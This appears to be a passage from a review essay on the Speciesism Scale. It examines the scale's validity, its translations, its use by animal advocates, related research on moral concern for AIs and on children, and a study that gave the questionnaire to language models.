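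The item on medical experiments is much better, because a consequentialist and a deontologist who both reject speciesism would both disagree with it. It describes experiments "that we would not perform on any human". The deontologist rejects the experiments anyway, and the consequentialist thinks that an experiment worth doing on an animal would be worth doing on a human if the suffering and the benefits were the same. The words "any human" also cover infants and people with severe mental disabilities, so a respondent can't easily defend the experiments by appealing to human intelligence.

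The item still leaves a gap because it is about what we *would* not do, rather than what we *should* not do. A consequentialist who thinks society is too squeamish about experimenting on humans could still agree with it.

Schenk and colleagues would replace concrete items with principles, such as that it is wrong to let animals suffer for human gain. This avoids disputes about conditions in laboratories, but it brings back the older problem, because the consequentialist would let anyone, human or animal, suffer for a large enough gain and so has to disagree with the principle. Caviola and colleagues' argument for concrete items, that people readily accept a principle and then reject what follows from it, also still applies.

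The donations in Study 4 are the strongest evidence that the scores reflect more than approval of the listed practices. Scores predicted how much people favoured dogs over pigs and severely disabled humans over chimpanzees, and no item mentions either choice. Approval of using animals could still explain part of this, since people comfortable with farming have a reason to value pigs in particular less.

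### Experiments that separate species from intelligence

Real animals differ from most humans in intelligence as well as species, but an experimenter can separate the two by stipulating how intelligent each being is. Piazza considers work that does this the most effective research on speciesism in Singer's sense.

Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, ran six such studies with 2,217 people. In Study 1a, 250 Americans read about mentally impaired humans and about chimpanzees, some with lower and some with higher mental capacities. A human and a chimpanzee at the same level had the same capacities, and all of them could feel pain equally. Participants then imagined that two individuals had a lethal disease, with medicine for only one. Study 1b, with 253 people, added chimpanzees with human or superhuman capacities.

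| Capacities | Save the human | Equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a: both lower | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| Study 1a: both higher | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| Study 1a: chimpanzee higher | 66% | 20% | 14% |
| Study 1b: equal | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Study 1b: chimpanzee higher | 53% | 18% | 29% |

Most people favoured the human even when the capacities were equal. Intelligence also mattered, because the preference weakened when the chimpanzee was more capable. It mattered more in choices between two chimpanzees, where 48% would save the more capable one, than in choices between two humans, where 32% would.

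Participants in Study 1a also filled in the Speciesism Scale, and those with higher scores favoured the human more in all four human–chimpanzee pairs. Higher scores also correlated with favouring the more capable chimpanzee, but not with favouring the more capable human. This is the best available answer to Piazza because, whatever the items are about, the scores correlate with a preference for humans that remains when intelligence and the capacity for pain are equal. However, the article gives the size of these correlations only in a supplement, and approval of using animals might correlate with the same preference.

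Later studies in *Humans first* found that many participants thought every being should put its own species first, so that a non-human would be right to save its own kind. Others tended to see humans as more valuable in an absolute sense. The questionnaire doesn't distinguish these views, since both groups could agree that animals always count for less than humans.

Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, used a similar design to ask why children care more about animals than adults do. They tested 64 adults and 58 children in the United States, and 91 adults and 94 children in Spain. The children were 6 to 10 years old. In the story, a magical snowfall had made some people and monkeys very smart and others much less smart, but all could feel the same pain. Participants chose which of two sinking boats to save, or said they couldn't decide. In the table, −1 means everyone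 saved the person and 1 means everyone saved the monkey.

| Person and monkey | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both smart | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Both less smart | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Less smart person, smart monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| Smart person, monkey smarter than any human | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

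Children favoured the person less than adults did in every row, although the difference among Americans in the third row was not significant. The first two rows matter most because children differed from adults even when the person and the monkey were equally smart. If children had merely cared less about intelligence, they should have chosen like adults there. Caviola and colleagues conclude that speciesism grows stronger with age. But Spanish children and adults did not differ significantly when choosing between one person and five monkeys.

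The average can be near zero even if many children valued one of the two more than the other. For the less smart pair, the mean and spread of the American children's answers imply that about seven in ten picked a side, with nearly equal numbers on each. Some may have had firm preferences for monkeys, and others may have been guessing.

Schenk and colleagues object to forced choices in general. If a participant has to save one being, any answer favours a species and so seems speciesist. People may also save an animal because it is useful, for example a pig as food. The first objection is weaker here, because both sets of experiments offered a neutral answer and many adults chose it.

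A harder problem is that the dilemmas are about death, and the stories equalise intelligence and pain but not lifespan. A person usually lives longer than a monkey and so may have more to lose, which would be a reason to save the person even under Singer's principle. Caviola and colleagues list lifespan, vulnerability and similarity to humans among the factors they did not control. A choice between relieving equal pain in a person and in a monkey would be closer to what Singer meant.

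### The scale in translation

Two psychologists in Turkey tested a translation of the Speciesism Scale on 256 students, 239 other adults, and 227 vegans and vegetarians. The item on chimpanzees' rights had average correlations with the other five items of only .01, .04 and .09 in the three samples. The usual minimum is .15, so the researchers dropped it. The remaining items fitted a single factor in each sample, with alphas of .71 to .72. Among 72 students who answered again about four weeks later, scores from the two occasions correlated at .79, somewhat below the American figure of .88.

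Vera and colleagues had to drop the same item from their Spanish version, but Suárez Yera found the original structure in hers. The Turkish researchers suspect that people found it hard to relate to a question about one species. But it is also the only reverse-scored item, and people who answer quickly may not notice that it is worded in the opposite direction. Testing a version with the chimpanzee item reworded so that agreement indicates speciesism, or with a second reverse-scored item about animals in general, would show which explanation is right.

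The Turkish results were partly as expected. Scores correlated with social dominance orientation (.33 among students and .28 among other adults), and each additional point multiplied the odds of choosing to volunteer for a human charity over an animal charity by 2.45 and 1.72, respectively. But scores did not predict whether people preferred to give money to rescued dogs or to cows saved from slaughter, which weakens the evidence from dogs and pigs in Study 4. People with higher scores were also slightly less prejudiced against refugees (−.15 and −.16). The researchers point out that hostility to refugees in Turkey is more common on the left.

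Turkish students averaged 2.02 and the other adults 1.88, far below the 3.64 of the first American sample. This gap doesn't establish that Turks are less speciesist, because the Turkish averages leave out an item, most of the participants were women, and the researchers recruited the adults through their own social media accounts. Vera and colleagues' average of 3.23 isn't comparable either, because their participants answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

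Even with matching samples and answer scales, comparing countries requires measurement invariance: people with the same underlying attitude must give the same answers, on average, in both countries. Suppose one country banned animal circuses long ago and another still has popular ones. Two equally speciesist people, one from each country, might answer the circus item differently because of local custom. Researchers test for invariance by fitting one model to both countries' data at once and checking whether each item has the same loading and baseline in both. The Turkish researchers fitted their samples separately and had no American data, so their results support using the scale within Turkey but not ranking Turkey against the United States.

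## How have animal advocates and moral circle researchers used the scale?

Effective animal advocacy uses evidence to work out which ways of helping animals achieve the most for the money and time spent. It is a branch of effective altruism, which asks the same question about doing good in general. An advocate can judge a campaign by what people eat or what shops sell, but those figures also change for reasons unrelated to attitudes. Meat sales fall when prices rise, and someone who gives up beef for her heart health may care no more about cows than before. A campaign may also change people's attitudes long before it changes what they eat, or it may concern laboratory animals, in which case a diet survey would miss its effect.

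Advocates therefore want to measure attitudes separately from diet. The Speciesism Scale helps because it has no item on food, so a researcher can test whether attitudes and diet change together without including diet in both measures.

### A questionnaire for advocates

Many advocates probably learned of the scale through Faunalytics' *A New, Validated Measure Of Speciesism*, a summary of the original paper. Faunalytics reprints all six items and explains the scoring, so any charity can use the scale. It also recommends the scale to advocates as one they can use "with confidence".

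The Faunalytics summary overstates the findings. It calls the correlations with sexism, racism and homophobia "sizeable", although the one with homophobia was only .17. It also reports that speciesism predicted every behaviour after controls, but it did not predict the choice of snack. The summary concludes from the four-week retest that people's speciesism doesn't change quickly, but nobody tried to change the participants' minds during those weeks, so the retest doesn't show how hard that would be for an advocate.

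The summary doesn't cover precision either, which matters to a small charity. If a charity gives the questionnaire to 20 volunteers before and after a workshop, measurement error alone could move the group's average by a third of a point, based on the first sample's standard error of 0.55 points per score. Without a comparison group, the charity also couldn't tell whether the workshop caused any larger change.

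### Imagining a pig's life

*Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities* (Ladak, Wilks and Anthis, 2023) tested perspective taking as an intervention by assigning people to it at random, as a proper test requires. Perspective taking means actively imagining what another individual thinks and feels, and some psychologists believe it helped to widen the moral circle in the past. Ladak and Anthis work at the Sentience Institute, which researches moral circle expansion.

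Experiments on prejudice between human groups usually compare people asked to imagine another person's feelings with people told to stay objective. If the two groups differ, imagining may have increased concern, or detachment may have reduced it. Ladak and colleagues therefore added a third group with no special instructions. All 271 participants, recruited in the United States, read the same article about a farmed pig that was kept in crowded confinement, harmed by it, and slaughtered. They then completed the full six-item Speciesism Scale (α = .86) and other measures.

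The table gives each group's averages, all on scales from 1 to 7. Participants showed how close they felt to the pig by choosing one of several pairs of circles with different amounts of overlap.

| Instruction | People | Empathic concern | Closeness to the pig | Speciesism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine how the pig feels | 90 | 4.71 | 3.86 | 2.98 |
| None | 89 | 4.35 | 3.35 | 3.27 |
| Stay objective and detached | 92 | 4.03 | 2.93 | 2.86 |

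The instructions changed what people attended to, but the three groups' speciesism scores did not differ significantly (p = .097). People who imagined the pig's feelings scored 0.29 points lower than people given no instructions, an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 0.7 points to an increase of about 0.1, so the result is consistent with either a useful reduction or no effect. With about 90 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.54 points.

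The detached group had the lowest speciesism, 0.41 points below the group with no instructions. On its own, that comparison would give a p-value of about .03, but it is one of three possible comparisons and would not be significant after correcting for that. Ladak and colleagues suggest that detachment may have helped people reason their way to the view that species doesn't matter morally. This would surprise advocates who rely on moving stories, and it needs a study designed to test it.

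The researchers also looked for indirect effects, in which the instruction changes a feeling and the feeling changes the attitude. They estimated how much the instruction changed empathic concern and how strongly empathic concern predicted speciesism among people who received the same instruction and felt equally close to the pig, then multiplied the two estimates. They did the same for closeness.

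Compared with staying detached, imagining the pig's feelings lowered speciesism by a standardised .04 (roughly 0.1 points on the scale) through empathic concern and .07 (roughly 0.2 points) through closeness. A remaining effect of .16 in the opposite direction cancelled these out. Compared with no instructions, imagining the pig's feelings had a significant indirect effect only through closeness (.04), and the lower limit of its confidence interval was .001.

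These three indirect effects were fragile. Ladak and colleagues repeated the analysis while controlling for general moral concern, measured as participants' average concern for dogs, other people, family, trees and rocks. Two of the effects on speciesism were then no longer significant: the effect through empathic concern in the comparison with detachment, and the effect through closeness in the comparison with no instructions. The third disappeared when they instead controlled for personal distress, diet, politics and other background factors.

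The evidence that perspective taking reduces speciesism by these routes is weak. The researchers could randomly assign the instructions but not how much empathy participants felt. A person who already cares about animals will probably feel more for the pig and also score lower on the scale, even if neither causes the other. Ladak and colleagues advise caution about interpreting this part of the analysis causally.

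The experiment also can't show whether the article about the pig reduced speciesism, because every participant read it. To test that, advocates would need a comparison group that reads about something else.

### From species to substrate

The Sentience Institute's interest in animals is part of a larger concern with expanding the moral circle. Pauketat (2021) writes in *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* that the institute regards this expansion as a key strategy for reducing the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, particularly among future AIs that can feel. Its researchers therefore began studying substratism, which means giving an AI less moral worth because it is made of non-biological material.

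In their second experiment, Ladak and colleagues replaced the pig with a software copy of a human brain that worked in a factory under unpleasant conditions. They also rewrote the six items, so that the first became "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". The 273 participants answered this adapted version (α = .92) instead of the original Speciesism Scale. The instructions again had no significant overall effect.

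Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, used six substratism items in a survey of 300 Americans, 17 of whom they excluded for failing an attention check. They cite the Speciesism Scale paper but did not give participants the scale. Pauketat's 2021 review also only cites the paper. The Sentience Institute measures substratism with two items in its AIMS survey of attitudes to AI. Of these projects, only the pig experiment measured speciesism, so the others provide no evidence about how people rank animals.

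Substratism was one of the strongest predictors in the 2022 survey, along with identifying as a science fiction fan, feeling positive emotions towards AIs, and believing that technology can have something like a spirit. Substratism predicted so well partly because the questions overlap. Pauketat and Anthis wanted to predict, among other outcomes, whether people think artificial beings' feelings are worth the same as human feelings, and someone who has agreed that artificial beings always count for less has almost answered that already.

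Replacing "animals" with "artificial beings" quickly produced a measure, but the original items came from a pool about circuses, hunting and laboratories. Ladak, Pauketat, Anthis, Loughnan and Wilks later developed a scale specifically for AIs in *Substratism* (*Computers in Human Behavior*, 2026). They ran five studies with 2,129 people in total and preregistered them all, recording their plans in advance.

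The researchers began building the substratism scale much as Caviola and colleagues had built the Speciesism Scale. They wrote a large pool of items, used factor analysis, and kept eight. A single factor described substratism best, whereas Caviola and colleagues found a second factor for the ethics of eating animals. Perhaps views of AIs form a simpler pattern because people have no habit as old and personal as eating meat to defend. Each scale's structure held up in two independent samples.

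Like the Speciesism Scale, the substratism scale predicted choices. Scores predicted whether people put humans and animals before AIs in moral dilemmas and donations, and whether they chose to learn about a charity for AI rights and its petition. The charity test resembles the earlier research's envelope about chimpanzees' rights, because a person's opinion of AI rights is likely to influence both her score and her choice.

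The two scales differ most in how they relate to other prejudices. Unlike speciesism in the studies by Caviola and colleagues, substratism in the new studies correlated weakly or not at all with prejudices against people and with the usual causes of those prejudices. It correlated instead with factors specific to AI, such as how threatened people felt by AI and how much they interacted with it. Before these studies, Pauketat had described substratism as a process similar to speciesism.

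A likely reason is that people disagree about whether AIs have feelings. Few people doubt that pigs feel pain, so someone who gives a pig's pain little weight is making a moral judgement, whereas someone who gives an AI little weight may believe that it feels nothing. She could oppose every kind of hierarchy among people and still score high on substratism, and she might give an AI's suffering full weight if she came to believe that it could suffer. Some people who dislike hierarchy may also distrust AI because powerful companies own it, which would weaken the correlation further. Both explanations are guesses, but the first could be tested by stipulating that an AI can suffer, much as the "Humans First" experiments stipulated a chimpanzee's intelligence.

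### Children and adolescents

If people learn to be speciesist, advocates would want to know when. McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022), in *The Development of Speciesism*, reworded the six items for children and added thumbs-up and thumbs-down pictures to the ends of the answer scale. The 479 participants in England were children aged 9 to 12, young adults aged 18 to 21, and adults aged 29 to 59. The adapted scale had an internal consistency of .75.

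Children had a mean score of 2.03, young adults 2.56 and adults 2.42. The children scored 0.58 standard deviations below the young adults and 0.38 below the adults, while the two older groups did not differ significantly. Faunalytics reported these findings to advocates in *Learning Not To Care About Animals*.

The children had low scores but did not treat all species alike. They thought that people should treat pigs as well as they treat other humans, but dogs slightly better than either. The six items can't detect a preference like this.

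The simpler wording also changed the item on experiments. The children's version is about testing medicines on animals that we wouldn't test on "humans", rather than on "any human", so a respondent can more easily think of healthy adults. All three age groups answered this version, so the change doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but it is one reason not to compare their scores with the American mean of 3.64.

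A later British study, *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* (McGuire, Bagus and colleagues, 2025), added teenagers. It surveyed 100 children aged 9 to 11, 76 adolescents aged 12 to 17, and 113 adults. With gender and views on eating meat held constant, adolescents scored 0.62 points higher on the scale (α = .71) than children and 0.49 points higher than adults. Children and adults did not differ significantly, which seems to contradict the earlier study.

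The contradiction may not be real, because the analysis seems to have included very few children. Its degrees of freedom imply 202 participants, 87 fewer than the full sample, and 87 children did not report their diet. If those are the missing participants, only 13 children remained, which would fit the large standard errors for the comparisons with children. The confidence interval for the gap between adults and children runs from about −0.4 to 0.7 points, which includes the gap of 0.39 in the earlier study. Controlling for views on meat may also have removed part of the age difference. The finding that adolescents score higher than adults is more secure, since it doesn't depend on the children's data.

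Bagus, Thiede and colleagues (2026), in *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals*, studied 571 Germans aged 8 to 74 to find the age at which speciesism rises fastest. Children who ate meat were no more speciesist than children who didn't, but speciesism rose with age among meat-eaters and stayed low among vegetarians and vegans. The steepest rise came at about age 17 (interval 13.5 to 22.5).

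That age may partly reflect the method. Bagus and colleagues gave pupils up to the age of 18 a child version on paper in school (α = .78), and gave adults the original wording online (α = .81). The steepest rise is therefore close to the age at which the questionnaire changed. Pupils read "Animals are worth less than humans", while adults read "Morally, animals always count for less than humans", and people may not answer the two in the same way. By contrast, everyone answered the same question about whether eating animals is okay, and approval rose fastest at about 14.

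None of these studies followed the same people as they grew up, so differences between generations could also explain some of the pattern. But their results fit the boat experiments by Caviola and colleagues, in which children favoured humans less than adults did. For advocates, the German results suggest that the teenage years matter most, since that is when meat-eaters' moral views begin to match their diet.

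### Language models

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to seven language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They tested the models because people increasingly use them for advice and education, and the answers could reinforce or challenge attitudes to animals. They gave each model each item 50 times and asked again whenever it didn't give a valid answer.

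The average scores ranged from 1.8 for DeepSeek-R1 to 3.3 for Llama 4 Maverick. The other models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Qwen3. All seven scored below the mean of about 3.6 in the first American sample, so they seemed less speciesist than people on the questionnaire.

However, when the models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always saved one human, even if the other boat held 100 dogs or 100 pigs. They favoured humans more strongly than either the adults or the children in an earlier study did.

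The two results are compatible because a model can reject circuses and the trade in animals, as a low score requires, and still put a human life first every time. This illustrates Piazza's objection. Saving the human isn't necessarily speciesist, either. Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that a human may have more years of good life ahead, or other people who depend on them.

They also used the "Humans First" dilemmas about whether to give medicine to a human or a chimpanzee. When the two had equal mental capacities, all seven models answered that it was equally right to save either, whereas people had favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacities, five of the models favoured the chimpanzee. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give more weight to mental capacity than to species, which would also explain why the models saved humans from the boats.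 However, the medicine dilemmas emphasised mental capacity, and the researchers don't know whether the models would have given a morally irrelevant trait as much weight if the dilemmas had emphasised that instead.

A separate test covered food, which the scale leaves out. Jotautaitė and colleagues showed 17 models 1,003 speciesist remarks, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. More than half of the remarks concerned animals used for meat. On average, the models classified 86% of the remarks as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classified 49% of the remarks about fur as morally wrong, compared with 28% of those about meat.

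The researchers are cautious about the questionnaire scores for two main reasons. They assume that the published surveys were in the models' training data, so a model may have learned which answers look ethical. Psychologists also validated the scale on humans, so in a language model it may measure something else, or nothing stable. The researchers also tried too few wordings to know how much the scores depend on phrasing. Asking one model the same question 50 times shows how consistent its answers are, but those answers can't be treated as coming from 50 respondents.

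Newer models have replaced all seven, so the scores don't show how a current chatbot would answer. A new test would be more informative if it included reworded items that the models could not have memorised and practical requests that don't mention ethics, such as planning a menu or a farm.
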